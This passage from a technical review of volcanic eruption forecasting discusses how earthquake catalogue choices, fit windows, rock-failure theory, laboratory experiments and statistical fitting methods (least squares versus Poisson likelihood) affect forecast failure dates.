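Salvage and Neuberg suggest that forecasts that fall too early may correctly date failure at depth, with the collapse following later at the surface. This is plausible, but an unknown delay could explain any early date. To use this idea in a forecast, forecasters would need to know the delay from previous events.

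The correlation threshold for matching events is also a judgement. An earlier study of the July 2003 swarms accepted correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 and found 7,100 similar events, while Salvage and Neuberg used 0.7 and found 2,241. For February 2010, no threshold would have produced a usable forecast, because only 10 of the 452 triggered events were true low-frequency earthquakes and only three of those resembled one another.

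Evidence from Kilauea in 2018 also weakens the general case for sorting earthquakes. Tepp analysed the 13 largest families of repeating earthquakes separately and found mostly the same behaviour as in all the earthquakes together. Sorting seems worth trying where a record mixes several sources, but the unsorted forecast should be kept for comparison.

### How small an earthquake to count

Every seismic network misses some earthquakes below a certain magnitude, called the completeness magnitude, and detects practically all of those at or above it. Missing a constant share of earthquakes does not change the forecast eruption date, as we saw in the inverse-rate plot, but the share often changes during unrest.

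In the earlier example, the true failure time is day 10. If overlapping signals hide 20 of the 50 earthquakes on day 8, the inverse rate for that day is 0.033 instead of 0.020, and a straight line through the five points reaches zero on day 11.2. A new seismometer has the opposite effect because it detects small earthquakes that the network used to miss, which makes a steady earthquake rate appear to accelerate.

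The usual remedy is to drop every earthquake below the completeness magnitude. However, raising the cutoff by one unit of magnitude leaves roughly a tenth as many earthquakes, so a cutoff one unit too high would reduce 50 a day to about 5, with far more random scatter. Tepp's catalogue from 2018 held 43,773 earthquakes of magnitude 1 and above but was complete only from about 2.5. Tepp removed 499 possible duplicates and relied on seismic moment instead of discarding the small events.

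Research at Kilauea also shows the risk of skipping these steps. Chastin and Main (2003), in *Statistical analysis of daily seismic event rate as a precursor*, counted earthquakes at all depths, without sorting them by type, in an area of 8.7 by 14.6 kilometres around the summit caldera. Many of the 35 eruptions between 1959 and 2000 had no clear acceleration before them, so they aligned the records by eruption date and added them together, a method called stacking. Stacking should largely cancel random fluctuations and reveal any pattern common to all the eruptions. The combined rate rose in the last 10 to 15 days before eruption.

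The rise did not appear in artificial records with the same statistics but scrambled timing, which is good evidence that it was not due to chance alone. A flaw in the catalogue could still have caused it, because scrambling would erase the effect of a flaw along with any real signal.

Bell and Kilburn later reexamined 57 eruptions and intrusions (underground movements of magma that do not reach the surface) at Kilauea from 1959 to 1984. When they limited the earthquakes by depth and kept only those above the completeness magnitude of 2.1, the average increase became much weaker, and what remained came largely from one sequence. Chastin and Main had reported that no single sequence dominated their stack, but they used different years and an unfiltered catalogue.

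In *Earthquakes are not enough warning for some volcanic eruptions* (Jarlett, 2013), Bell gives two reasons for the earlier result. The equipment became more sensitive over the years and recorded more small earthquakes, and the earlier studies had counted some data twice. Better equipment would give later sequences more weight in the average, but it would not by itself create a two-week rise before each eruption. Double counting could create such a rise directly. For instance, if two eruptions come a few days apart, earthquakes from one burst can be included in the stack for both dates.

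Some acceleration remained after the stricter treatment. Earthquake rates rose for weeks to months before a small group of eruptions and intrusions, but for most there was no consistent increase until a few hours beforehand. Jarlett reports that the long warnings came before eruptions from an overpressurised magma chamber, and the short ones before eruptions linked to slip on the volcano's flanks. The average of the two groups describes neither, and a forecaster who expected two weeks of acceleration before every eruption would usually not have seen it.

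### How long to make the time bins

To convert earthquake counts into rates, the analyst divides time into bins. Short bins can capture fast changes but contain few earthquakes. An empty bin has a rate of zero, whose inverse is undefined, so the analyst must drop empty bins or merge them with others. Dropping them makes the early rate look too high. Long bins reduce scatter but leave fewer data points, and the most recent bin mixes the current rate with older, slower activity.

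The average rate over a bin belongs near the middle of the bin. Plotting it at the end, when the count becomes available, is an easy mistake that moves the whole line half a bin later. With two-day bins, the example record gives a forecast of day 9.9 if the points sit in the middle of each bin and day 10.9 if they sit at the end. The shift hardly matters with ten-minute bins and a forecast several days ahead, but it is large with daily bins and only two days left.

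The right bin length depends on how fast the volcano changes. Chastin and Main used daily counts for a trend lasting one or two weeks. At Tungurahua, where the whole sequence lasted about a day, Bell and colleagues plotted rates over 15-minute intervals. They fitted the model to the times of individual earthquakes rather than to bins, which requires a different statistical treatment of the counts.

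At Soufrière Hills, Salvage and Neuberg averaged the event rate over each whole swarm because activity usually slows before a swarm ends. Ten-minute rates would have risen and fallen within each swarm, hiding the increase from one swarm to the next. This left very few points to fit, sometimes only three. If changing the bin length from six hours to eight moves the forecast by a day, the record is not good enough to forecast a date to the nearest day.

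### Where to start the fit

Monitoring records usually include months of quiet background before activity accelerates, and including this background distorts a straight-line forecast. Suppose the example volcano produces a steady 10 earthquakes a day for eight days before its rate starts to rise. A line fitted to the longer record, with a point every two days, reaches zero on day 15.6 instead of day 10. The mistake is visible in the plot because the points lie above the line in the middle and below it at both ends. But an accelerating sequence with α above 2 curves in the same direction, so the shape alone does not prove that the record starts too early.

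Starting too late removes this bend but leaves only a few points, each of which strongly affects the forecast date, as with Saito's landslide at Asamushi.

Chastin and Main's stack from Kilauea shows that the choice of window can change which model fits best. Over the last 100 days before the eruption, random variation around a constant rate described the data better than any accelerating curve. Over the last 15 days, the straight inverse-rate line fit best and put the eruption within five days of the end of the record, at 95% confidence. They measured both windows back from the eruption date, which a forecaster does not have, so a forecaster cannot know when the last 15 days have begun.

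The end of the window can also matter. Tepp split each Kilauea cycle at the point where the average earthquake magnitude stopped rising. The earlier part accelerated more clearly than the full cycle, with α about 0.5 higher, and in the later part moment accumulated at a nearly constant rate. Fitting only the earlier part would suggest that the process was approaching failure, although the full record shows that the acceleration did not continue.

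Forecasters can check how much the predicted eruption date depends on where the data used in the fit begin by moving that starting point earlier and later. If plausible starting points give dates spread over a week, the forecaster should report that range rather than a single date.

### An automatic procedure at White Island

A computer can also make these choices by fixed rules. *Using volcanic tremor for eruption forecasting at White Island volcano, New Zealand* (2015) describes an algorithm that takes RSAM from one station, looks for episodes of increasing tremor and fits the Failure Forecast Method to them. Its developers chose the form of the model that best suited the tremor by comparing the differences between data and fit. The algorithm gives a "failure window", a period in which an eruption is likely, instead of a single time.

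The test covered August 2011 to January 2014, when the volcano had five small eruptions. Four of them occurred inside a failure window. The forecasts came only a few hours ahead, but that could be enough to keep people off the island. The probability of an eruption on any day inside a window was 0.21, about 37 times the probability of 0.0057 for any day in the whole period.

These figures also give a rough estimate of false alarms. If the four eruptions fell on different days, a probability of 0.21 per day implies about 19 days inside failure windows, about 15 of which would have passed without an eruption. That is few unnecessary warning days out of roughly 880, but anyone who acted on the windows would still have been wrong on about four days out of five.

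The result comes from a hindsight simulation. The developers tuned the algorithm on the same 30 months they used to score it, so it will probably do worse on later eruptions. Running the algorithm unchanged on later data would test this.

Automation also leaves the cause of the tremor uncertain. *Geophysical signature of unrest episodes at active volcanic systems* (2015), a University of Canterbury thesis with the same main results, attributes the tremor before the four eruptions to material failing under magma pressure. The journal article more cautiously suggests that both slow rock failure and moving fluids may have contributed. The four episodes fitted the equation about equally well but had different mixtures of frequencies.

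An algorithm that depends on one station also stops working when that station goes offline. A newer forecasting model for Whakaari, described in Earth Sciences New Zealand's *New tool can forecast eruptions when volcano data goes offline*, combines gas emissions with tremor and earthquake rates so that forecasts depend less on a single data stream.

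## Checking whether the volcano meets the assumptions

A straight inverse-rate line can come from fracturing rock, but a source moving towards the station or a change in the seismic network can produce one too. Before trusting the date, a forecaster has to ask whether the volcano is behaving like the breaking materials that Voight's relation describes. The forecast depends on five assumptions:

1. Stress and temperature in the rock stay nearly constant while the precursor accelerates.
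2. One process produces most of the record.
3. Damage feeds on itself, so that each crack makes the next one easier.
4. The trend so far will continue until the rock fails.
5. The rock fails as a whole ("bulk failure") at about the time the eruption begins.

Volcanologists cannot observe rock breaking several kilometres underground, so they test these assumptions indirectly, using theory, laboratory samples and comparisons of different records from the same volcano.

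### Why cracks speed each other up

Kilburn notes in *Forecasting Volcanic Eruptions* that most volcano-tectonic earthquakes before an eruption have magnitudes of 0 to 2 and come from faults roughly 10 to 100 metres across. For a fault to slip, its edge has to grow, which happens when smaller cracks just ahead of it join up. Those cracks grow in the same way from even smaller ones.

A crack relaxes the rock along its sides and concentrates stress at its tips. As the crack lengthens, the stress at its tips rises, so each new step needs less extra push from the magma and comes sooner. The rock fails when the time between steps falls to zero. Earlier researchers often attributed the acceleration to stress corrosion, a gradual weakening of the rock at crack tips. Kilburn derives the same acceleration for rock whose strength stays constant, so we cannot tell from an accelerating record which of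 the two is happening.

This account leads to Voight's relation in a few lines. Kilburn takes the concentrated stress to grow in proportion to N, the number of earthquakes so far, and the earthquake rate to grow exponentially with that stress:

rate = r₀ × e^(γN)

where r₀ is the rate at the start and γ is a constant. N itself grows at the earthquake rate, so differentiating gives

acceleration = γ × rate²

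This is Voight's relation with α = 2 and A = γ.

Because γ depends only on properties of the rock, Kilburn can estimate it without any data from the volcano:

γ = π × (failure stress / tensile strength)² × (tensile strength / stiffness)

The first ratio is between 2 and 4 for rock that fails by stretching, and the second is about one ten-thousandth, so γ should be roughly 0.0013 to 0.0050 per earthquake. The line for Soufrière Hills in November 1995 has a slope of 0.0024, and the line for Pinatubo in 1991 has a slope of 0.0064, slightly above the expected range. Kilburn widens the range to 0.001–0.01 and counts both as consistent. This is fair because the inputs are known only roughly, but two volcanoes are a weak test.

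A forecaster can still use the estimate as a check. A slope well above 0.01 may mean that the straight line is spurious, or that the network is missing earthquakes, which also steepens the line.

### Steady stress and steady temperature

Magma forcing its way into a volcano keeps adding stress, which seems to contradict the first assumption. Kilburn resolves this by dividing the added stress into a part that the rock stores, like a stretched spring, and a part that it loses when faults slip. Early in the unrest, the rock stores nearly all the added stress. Later the rock reaches its limit, and any further stress goes into breaking the rock. From then on, the stress in the rock stays at its failure value, even though the magma is still pushing.

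The resulting relation between earthquakes and ground movement does not involve time. In the early stage, which Kilburn calls quasi-elastic, the number of earthquakes rises exponentially as the ground moves. In the later, inelastic stage, it rises in proportion to the movement. This pattern appeared before eruptions at Kilauea in 1972, Rabaul in Papua New Guinea in 1994 and El Hierro in the Canary Islands in 2011. The Rabaul sequence lasted 23 years and the other two about three months each.

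To turn this into a forecast, we need to know how fast the magma supplies stress. If the supply is steady, the ground at first moves at a constant speed while the earthquake rate grows exponentially (α = 1). Later, the inverse rates of both ground movement and earthquakes fall along a straight line (α = 2). Kilburn therefore regards the Failure Forecast Method as a special case of the wider relation, valid when the stress supply is constant. If the supply varies, the plot of earthquakes against ground movement keeps its shape, but the inverse rate need not follow a straight line. At Rabaul, the earthquake rate varied between about 100 and 10,000 a month and peaked halfway through the 23 years. The inverse rate of uplift fell along a straight line only in the last two years.

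In 2016, Hao and colleagues derived an equation like Voight's from a simpler model, a bundle of fibres stretched between two rigid clamps. Each fibre has its own breaking point, and when one breaks, the remaining fibres share its load equally. If the breaking points are spread evenly from zero upwards, the bundle carries its greatest load when half of the fibres have broken, and any further load makes it collapse.

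Near that maximum, the curve of stress against strain looks like the top of a parabola. It is almost flat there, so a small increase in stress produces a large increase in strain. Working this through gives

d²ε/dσ² = k × (dε/dσ)³

where ε is strain, σ is stress and k is a constant. This is Voight's relation with stress in place of time and an exponent of 3. In simulations of bundles with 10,000 fibres, k differed from one bundle to the next but the exponent stayed at 3. If stress rises at a constant rate, it can stand in for time, and α is then 3.

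A steady supply of stress gives α = 2 in Kilburn's theory and α = 3 in the fibre model. A straight-line forecast is correct if α is 2 but dangerously late if it is 3. The difference between the models seems to come from how the material breaks. In the fibre model, fibres snap as soon as they are overloaded, and the load has to keep rising to break more of them. In Kilburn's theory, cracks keep growing while the stress in the rock stays the same.

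The laboratory values of α that Hao and colleagues collected in 2017 show the same split. Tests at constant stress gave 1.74 to 2.1, while marble and granite averaged 2.96 when a machine steadily pushed the ends of the sample together. Most published values for volcanoes are close to 2 or below, which favours Kilburn's account, but Hao and colleagues do not settle whether loading explains the differences. Using stress directly would avoid assuming a steady supply, but observatories measure ground movement, not the stress in the rock.

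Temperature matters most when the material that breaks is magma rather than the colder rock around it. Magma flows when deformed slowly and breaks when deformed quickly. Vasseur, Wadsworth and Dingwell (2018), in *Forecasting Multiphase Magma Failure at the Laboratory Scale Using Acoustic Emission Data*, put the boundary where the strain rate multiplied by the magma's relaxation time (the time it needs to flow and relieve stress) reaches about 0.01. Their glass samples at 550 °C had a relaxation time of 100 seconds, and the press deformed them by a thousandth of their length each second. The product was 0.1, so they broke. Glass hot enough to relax more than ten times faster would have flowed under the same press. Heating or cooling in a volcanic conduit could therefore change the number of earthquakes without bringing an eruption closer or delaying it.

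### One dominant process

Kilburn's theory is about "closed" volcanoes, where magma has to break a new path to the surface. This applies to volcanoes that have been quiet for centuries, and to flank eruptions at volcanoes that already have an open summit vent. In an open conduit, the magma's viscosity and its friction against the walls hold it back. The inverse-rate plot may still work there, as it did at Tungurahua, but its slope would not have the meaning Kilburn gives it.

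The theory also assumes that many small faults are scattered through the rock. If a fault about as long as the deforming region slips, a few large earthquakes dominate the record, too few to show a regular trend.

Plotting the earthquake count against ground movement is a useful check because it combines two records. If the inverse earthquake rate falls along a straight line, the count should rise in proportion to the ground movement. If the count still curves upwards against the movement, the rock is probably in the early stage, and the straight inverse-rate line may be a coincidence.

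Forecasters who monitor only ground movement can miss an approaching eruption. Before the February 1972 eruption of Mauna Ulu, on the flank of Kilauea, the ground tilted at a constant rate for weeks while the earthquake rate doubled about every 16 days. A forecaster with only a tiltmeter could easily have thought the volcano was stable.

Earthquakes do not reveal all of the damage either. *Seismic events miss important kinematically governed grain scale mechanisms during shear failure* describes an experiment that recorded sound from porous rock and X-rayed it at the same time. The researchers slowed the failure from about one minute to about 50 minutes and took eighteen three-dimensional scans. The sound recordings missed important changes among the grains. Strain that concentrated early in one part of the sample did not necessarily cause the rock to fail there, so an early cluster of small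 earthquakes may not mark where the final break will occur.

### Will the trend continue?

Between the exponential rise that ended in July 1995 and the straight inverse-rate line of November, the earthquake rate at Soufrière Hills held at about 17 a day from mid-August to the end of September. In September the volcano might have seemed to be settling down. Kilburn suggests that strong patches of rock can keep cracks from joining for a while, and warns that a steady rate after exponential growth is not a sign of stability. (The observatory added seismic stations in late July, so the rates before and after are not strictly comparable.)

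If α switches from 1 to 2, values between 1 and 2 may have no physical meaning. Kilburn suspects that some come from fitting one curve across both stages. A value of 1.5 from a past eruption would then depend on how much of each stage the record included, and would be a poor guide to the next eruption.

The theory gives a rough idea of when the switch should come. The exponential stage should last two to four times its characteristic time, which is how long the rate takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. At Soufrière Hills, the characteristic time was 56 days and the stage lasted at least 212 days, or 3.8 times as long. At Mauna Ulu, the characteristic time was 23 days and the eruption began almost as soon as four characteristic times had passed, which left no time for a useful straight inverse-rate line to form.

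Even when the line does form, it takes time to recognise. Kilburn recommends waiting until the inverse rate has halved, by which time at least half of the final acceleration has passed. At volcanoes like Soufrière Hills, that acceleration lasts about ten days, so the forecaster would have at most about five days left.

The most recent work by Hao's group turns the drift of the forecast date into information. In *Pseudoprospective forecasting of failure time* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), they fit a straight line to only the latest few inverse rates, note the forecast date, and repeat this as each new measurement arrives. If the precursor follows Voight's relation, the forecast date moves along a straight line of its own:

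forecast date = (α − 1) × t_f + (2 − α) × today's date

The forecast date equals the current date at t_f for any value of α. The forecaster can therefore extend the line of forecasts to the day when the two dates will be equal.

In the made-up record with α = 1.5, the true failure time is day 10. A line drawn tangent to the inverse-rate curve on day 4 forecasts failure on day 7. The tangent on day 6 forecasts day 8, and the tangent on day 8 forecasts day 9. Each forecast is too early, but the forecast date moves later by only half a day per day, so the current date catches up with it on day 10.

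Hao and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic data, three laboratory experiments and one record of daily tilt before a volcanic eruption. For the tilt record, where α was about 1.54, they estimated the failure time in three ways, and the estimates were less than two days apart. Some fits used only three points, and the upper end of their 95% error range was sometimes infinite, so the researchers used a 90% range instead. A test on one past eruption cannot show how well the procedure would work in real time.

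The procedure does not require knowing α, but α must stay constant. During exponential growth, the forecast date stays a fixed number of days ahead. Applied to the exponential curve for Soufrière Hills in the first half of 1995, the procedure would have put the eruption 56 days away on every day it was run. This pattern is easy to recognise because the forecast date moves one day later each day, and it means the record does not yet contain a failure time.

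Lei and Sornette (2026), in *Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems*, estimate the failure date from the early part of the record instead. A loaded material often deforms more and more slowly at first, reaches a minimum speed and then accelerates. Across laboratory samples, landslides, rockfalls and glaciers, the total time to failure was about 1.53 times the time to the minimum. Individual cases can be far from this average. The Veslemannen rockslide in Norway reached its minimum speed 9 days after a surge that followed rain, and it collapsed on day 22, whereas the average ratio would have given day 14.

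Lei and Sornette also found that an outside shock such as heavy rain can restart the sequence, so they expect false alarms. Their data include no volcanoes, but a new pulse of magma could plausibly have the same effect.

### Breaking glass with and without bubbles

Even when the load is steady and only one process is at work, some materials give much better warning of failure than others. In *Heterogeneity*, Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015) tested whether this depends on how uneven the material is inside. They heated glass beads until they fused, stopping at different stages to get samples containing 0 to 45% gas by volume. From these they drilled cylinders 25 mm wide and 50 mm long, heated them to about 550 °C and squeezed them until they broke. Sensors recorded acoustic emissions, the tiny bursts of sound from cracking, which are the laboratory equivalent of earthquakes.

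For each sample, they fitted the power law to the emissions from the first 90% of the time to failure and compared the forecast with the actual break. The forecasts were fairly accurate for samples with more than 20% gas. Below 20%, the error could exceed the full duration of the test. These errors were also dangerous because the denser samples broke before the forecast time.

Bubbles make failure easier to forecast because they give cracks many places to start and stop, so damage builds up in small steps and accelerates smoothly over a long period. Dense glass has few places for cracks to start. It produces fewer acoustic emissions, and their rate looks more exponential than hyperbolic before a single crack runs through the whole sample.

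The 2015 experiment by Vasseur and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of heterogeneity from that of gas content, because they defined their heterogeneity index to rise in direct proportion to gas content over the range they tested. The bubbly samples were also softer and weaker, so any of these properties could have affected the results.

In a follow-up study, *Does an inter-flaw length control the accuracy of rupture forecasting*, Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2017) added sandstone, limestone and welded volcanic debris, and compared the distance between pores with the length a crack can reach before its growth becomes unstable. The forecasts were good where cracks could bridge the gap between pores, but samples with wider gaps broke early, with errors as high as 100% at 3% porosity. A correction based on pore spacing removed most of the bias, but it still needs testing on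 new samples because they derived it from the same ones.

### How much of the sequence a forecast needs

In 2018, Vasseur, Wadsworth and Dingwell tested forecasts made from incomplete records, which are what forecasters usually have. They used 42 samples of fused glass beads and of volcanic rock from Mount Meager in Canada, each about 20 mm wide and 40 mm long. They cut each record off after 70, 80 or 90% of the time to failure and repeated the forecast.

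The advantage of heterogeneous material appears only late in the sequence. Forecasts for porous samples were good once about 80% of the time to failure had passed for the glass and about 90% for the rock. Before then, the errors were large and the forecasts were worse than those for dense samples. More data did not improve the forecasts for dense samples, and their scatter grew slightly.

Losing the beginning of the record mattered much less. This is reassuring for volcanoes, where observatories often install instruments after the unrest has started.

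If the same fractions held for a volcano with 50 days of unrest, a good forecast would become possible five to ten days before failure. However, the forecaster could not tell that 80% of the time had passed without knowing the failure time. It is more practical to check whether the forecast date has stopped changing much as new data arrive, as Hao and colleagues suggested in 2017 for their own version of the method.

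Tests that break rock with fluid pressure are closer to what magma does. *Random forest forecasting of time to failure for Granite hydraulic fracturing* applied the inverse-rate plot to fourteen such experiments on granite. The plot was noisy at first, and the useful trend, straight or curved, again appeared late, about 40 seconds before failure.

### From a five-centimetre cylinder to a volcano

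These results could apply to volcanoes if cracking works the same way at every size. Kilburn's equations depend on the ratio of the applied stress to the material's strength, which can be the same in a small cylinder and in a cubic kilometre of crust. Saito's data on landslides, Voight's data on metals and data from some volcanoes follow similar curves. This supports using the same equation, but it does not show that the forecast errors will be the same.

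Vasseur, Wadsworth and Dingwell estimated the length of fractures in a volcano by assuming that fracture length multiplied by signal frequency is the same there as in the laboratory. Laboratory cracks of a thousandth to a tenth of a millimetre produce signals of 10,000 to 1,000,000 hertz, while volcano-tectonic earthquakes have frequencies of 1 to 10 hertz. The fractures producing these earthquakes would therefore be between a millimetre and 100 metres long. Kilburn's faults of 10 to 100 metres fit inside this range, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence.

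Vasseur and colleagues acknowledge that bubbles less than a millimetre wide are unlikely to control how a whole volcano breaks. Larger flaws might, and the spacing between them would then determine the size of the forecast error. The laboratory result explains why some eruptions might be easier to forecast than others, but a forecaster would need to know how far apart the important flaws are under a particular volcano to judge whether its eruptions are among them.

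Size may also make the warning signs harder to see. In *Emergent patterns of localized damage as a precursor to catastrophic failure*, Lennartz-Sassinek, Zaiser and colleagues (2013) simulated a breaking material as a grid of electrical fuses, where each burnt-out fuse pushes more current through the others. They found a clear pattern of damage around the place where the final break began when they averaged many simulations, but they could not pick it out in a single simulation, and a real volcano provides only one run at a time. The pattern was even harder to see in larger grids because it grew much more slowly than the number of fuses.

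This is a serious objection to looking for the spot where a volcano will break. It is a weaker objection to the Failure Forecast Method, which uses the total rate of damage and does not need its location. The fuse model is also two-dimensional and leaves out the growth of cracks over time under a constant load, on which Kilburn's theory is based.

Laboratory samples and volcanoes also differ in how they are loaded. Vasseur and colleagues deformed their samples at a constant speed and let the stress change, whereas a volcano may be closer to constant pressure or a constant inflow of magma. *Acoustic Emission Cascade Predicting Progression to Failure of Rock and Bone* (2025) notes that earlier forecasts of rock failure from acoustic emissions had also used changing loads, and aims to test Voight's relation on granite beams under a constant load.

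Most importantly, the press in these experiments kept going until the sample broke, so the tests can measure the error in a forecast failure date but not how often an accelerating record leads to no failure at all.

### When the rock breaks and the magma stalls

Even if the Failure Forecast Method correctly forecasts when the rock will break, an eruption may not follow. Kilburn writes the probability of an eruption from a closed volcano as the product of three probabilities: that the rock fails, that the break reaches a body of magma, and that the magma can rise through it to the surface. If these were 80%, 80% and 50%, the chance of an eruption would be 32%.

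The break can miss the magma because failure does not always start next to it. Failure may start at the tip of a large fault, where stress concentrates, or in rock that hot water has weakened, and must then spread to the magma. Even if failure starts at the magma's edge, the magma needs enough pressure to push up through the new crack.

Magma that starts to rise can still stall before it reaches the surface. Caricchi (2021) lists the main influences as the gas in the magma, the heat it loses to the surrounding rock, the strength of that rock, the local stress, and the energy and volume that the reservoir can supply. Magma will stall in the crack it has opened if it cools too much on the way up or if the reservoir supplies too little.

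São Jorge, an island in the Azores, came close to erupting in 2022. Stephen Hicks, a seismologist at University College London, and colleagues studied about 18,000 earthquakes from the episode, along with measurements of ground movement. A sheet of magma rose from the upper mantle in a matter of hours, according to Scientific American, and mostly without earthquakes. The magma rose through an existing, heavily fractured fault zone, so it did not have to break through solid rock. It then met a rigid barrier, lost fluids and stalled about 1,600 metres below the surface.

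Hicks and colleagues attribute an intense, months-long swarm of earthquakes to magma branching out and fluids escaping sideways along the fault. The record did not meet the method's assumptions, because the magma's ascent produced little acceleration to fit and the many earthquakes that occurred did not lead up to an eruption.

*Failed magmatic eruptions* (Moran, Newhall and Roman, 2011) defines a failed eruption as one in which magma gets close to the surface but does not reach it. Rapidly escalating earthquake swarms, gas release and ground movement are good signs that an eruption is likely, but all of them have also accompanied failed eruptions. Moran and colleagues note that data on such cases are scarce, which leaves forecasters with little basis for estimating the last two probabilities in Kilburn's product.

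## Fitting the failure time and stating its error

Even when a volcano meets the method's assumptions and does erupt, the forecast date depends on how the analyst fits the curve, because earthquake counts scatter around their trend. A volcano that averages 50 earthquakes a day may well produce 43 one day and 58 the next without any change underground. The fitting procedure affects how far this scatter moves the forecast date and how large an error the forecaster gives for that date. Much of the evidence comes from Andrew Bell, Mark Naylor, Ian Main and co-workers at the University of Edinburgh, who tested the usual procedure in 2011 and found it badly suited to earthquakes.

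### Why least squares fails on inverse rates

The usual procedure is ordinary least squares, which finds the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. It gives every point the same weight. This makes sense if the points all scatter around the trend by about the same amount, in a symmetric, bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

If earthquakes occur independently of one another, the number per day instead follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The typical scatter (the standard deviation) is then the square root of the expected count, or about 3 earthquakes when the trend predicts 10 and about 7 when it predicts 50. Bell and colleagues take the Poisson description from *A Poisson model for earthquake frequency uncertainties in seismic hazard analysis* (Greenhough and Main, 2008).

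Taking the inverse makes the lowest counts the most uncertain. If the expected count is N, the count scatters by √N, but its inverse scatters by about N^(−3/2). In the earlier five-point record, which rises from 10 earthquakes a day on day 0 to 50 on day 8, the inverse rate is uncertain by about 0.032 on day 0 and 0.003 on day 8. Least squares gives every point the same weight, even though the oldest is eleven times as uncertain as the newest. A chance drop in the day 0 count from 10 to 7 moves the forecast from day 10 to day 8.8, while a drop in the day 8 count from 50 to 40 moves it only to day 10.4.

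Inverting the counts also makes the scatter lopsided. Counts of 5 and 15 are equally far from 10, but their inverses, 0.2 and 0.067, lie 0.1 above and 0.033 below the correct value of 0.1. Over many chance outcomes, the inverse of a count that should be 10 averages about 0.113, while the inverse of a count that should be 50 averages 0.0204, almost exactly the correct 0.02. Because the early counts are low, the early points lie too high on average, which makes the line too steep and the date too early. In the example, a line through the average inverse counts reaches zero on day 9.7.

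Records of ground movement have a similar problem. An instrument's error is often about the same size whether the ground moves slowly or quickly, so the original rates may well have Gaussian scatter. But the same error changes the inverse of a slow early rate much more than the inverse of a fast late one.

Fitting a curve to the running total does not solve the problem, because each value includes all the earlier ones. A chance excess in the first week raises every later point, so the errors are not independent. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011), in *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, reject any regression on totals and consider the resulting statistics invalid. A high R² is especially unconvincing here, since most smooth rising curves will fit a rising total closely.

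An error band computed from a least-squares line depends on the same assumptions as the line. The 97.5% bands that Cornelius and Voight drew may therefore be too wide or too narrow even for a volcano that follows Voight's relation exactly.

### Fitting the counts instead of their inverses

A generalized linear model leaves the counts as they are and puts the curve into the model instead. Bell and colleagues write the power law as

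rate = (a + bt)^(−p)

where a = k^(−1/p) × t_f and b = −k^(−1/p). The expression in brackets is a straight line that falls to zero at the failure time, so

t_f = −a/b

When p = 1, this is the line on the inverse-rate plot, but the software compares predicted counts with observed counts without inverting the data. The analyst chooses the exponent and the type of scatter, Poisson for earthquakes or Gaussian for ground movement.

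For earthquakes, the software looks for the values of a and b that make the observed counts most probable. This means maximising

Σ [nᵢ ln(μᵢ) − μᵢ]

where nᵢ is the number of earthquakes in time bin i and μᵢ is the number the curve predicts for that bin. An empty bin causes no difficulty because the formula never divides by the count. Standard packages for Python, Matlab and R can do the calculation, so it takes hardly more work than least squares.

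The table compares the two procedures on the five-point record. Both assume α = 2 except in the last two rows.

| Change to the record or the fit | Date from least squares | Date from Poisson model |
|---|---|---|
| None | day 10 | day 10 |
| 7 earthquakes instead of 10 on day 0 | day 8.8 | day 9.8 |
| 40 earthquakes instead of 50 on day 8 | day 10.4 | day 10.8 |
| Assume α = 1.5 | day 15.0 | day 14.0 |
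| Assume α = 3 | day 7.7 | day 8.5 |

The Poisson model almost ignores the small change on day 0 but responds more strongly to the one on day 8, because it gives large counts more weight. Overall this is an improvement, as a first-order error calculation gives a standard error of about 0.6 days for the Poisson model and 1.4 days for least squares. However, the extra weight on recent counts is a disadvantage if the last count is low because earthquakes overlapped and the network missed some. The Poisson model accounts for random variation in the counts, but not for missing data unless the analyst adds a correction.

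A wrong exponent shifts the date much more than either chance error does. Assuming α = 1.5 puts the date four or five days late, when only two days remain. The software can estimate α instead, but five counts contain little information about it, so the standard error of the date rises from 0.6 days to about three days.

### Fitting the times of individual earthquakes

Binning earthquakes discards their exact times. Maximum likelihood can use these times directly, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a bin length.

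Let λ(t) be the expected earthquake rate at time t. The probability of an earthquake in a very short interval dt is λ(t)dt, and the probability of no earthquake between two times is e raised to minus the integral of λ between them. Multiplying these probabilities along the whole record and taking the logarithm gives

log-likelihood = Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

where tᵢ are the earthquake times and T is the end of the record. The sum is large when the curve is high at the times when earthquakes occurred. The integral is the total number of earthquakes the curve predicts, and subtracting it penalises a curve that predicts too many.

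For the power law λ(t) = k(t_f − t)^(−p), the integral is

k × [t_f^(1−p) − (t_f − T)^(1−p)] / (1 − p)

when p is not 1, and k × ln[t_f / (t_f − T)] when it is. A computer searches for the values of k, p and t_f that give the highest log-likelihood. The curve has to remain finite up to T, so the failure time always falls after the end of the record. Least squares has no such restriction.

The formula assumes that earthquakes are independent. The long-period earthquakes at Tungurahua in July 2013 were not, because they came at nearly regular intervals. In *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes*, Ignatieva, Bell and Worton (2018) compared four models of the intervals on that record. They used Bayesian fitting, which combines the likelihood with prior expectations about p. A gamma distribution includes the Poisson case but has an extra parameter for regularity. The average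 interval at Tungurahua was about 1.5 times the standard deviation, whereas a Poisson process would make the two equal.

The Poisson model fitted these intervals badly but forecast the explosion almost as well as the gamma model. With data up to 200 minutes before the explosion, both models gave a central estimate about two hours late. The gamma model's 95% range ran from about one hour before the explosion to 5.4 hours after it, and the Poisson model's from 1.5 hours before to 6.4 hours after. In simulations with even more regular earthquakes, the gamma range became much narrower while the Poisson range stayed about the same. Ignoring how regular the earthquakes are therefore affects the stated error more than the forecast time.

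The inverse Gaussian model fitted the intervals best, but it forecast worse than the other models until very close to the explosion. Ignatieva and colleagues suspect it fitted so well because earthquakes were missing late in the sequence.

Randomly removing 5% of the earthquakes from simulated records, to test the effect of an incomplete catalogue, moved the forecasts one to two hours later for most of the sequence. The overlapping earthquakes near the end of the real record caused larger errors. The gamma and Poisson estimates were most accurate about 5.3 hours before the explosion, but the final estimates were about six hours too late.

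### Tests on simulated records, sandstone and Etna

Bell and colleagues compared least squares with the generalized linear model on simulated sequences that followed a power law with p = 0.8 and failed on day 1,000. They used 1,000 sequences of ground strain with a little Gaussian noise and 1,000 sequences of earthquakes with Poisson scatter. For each sequence, they made forecasts from the data available at days 750, 850 and 950.

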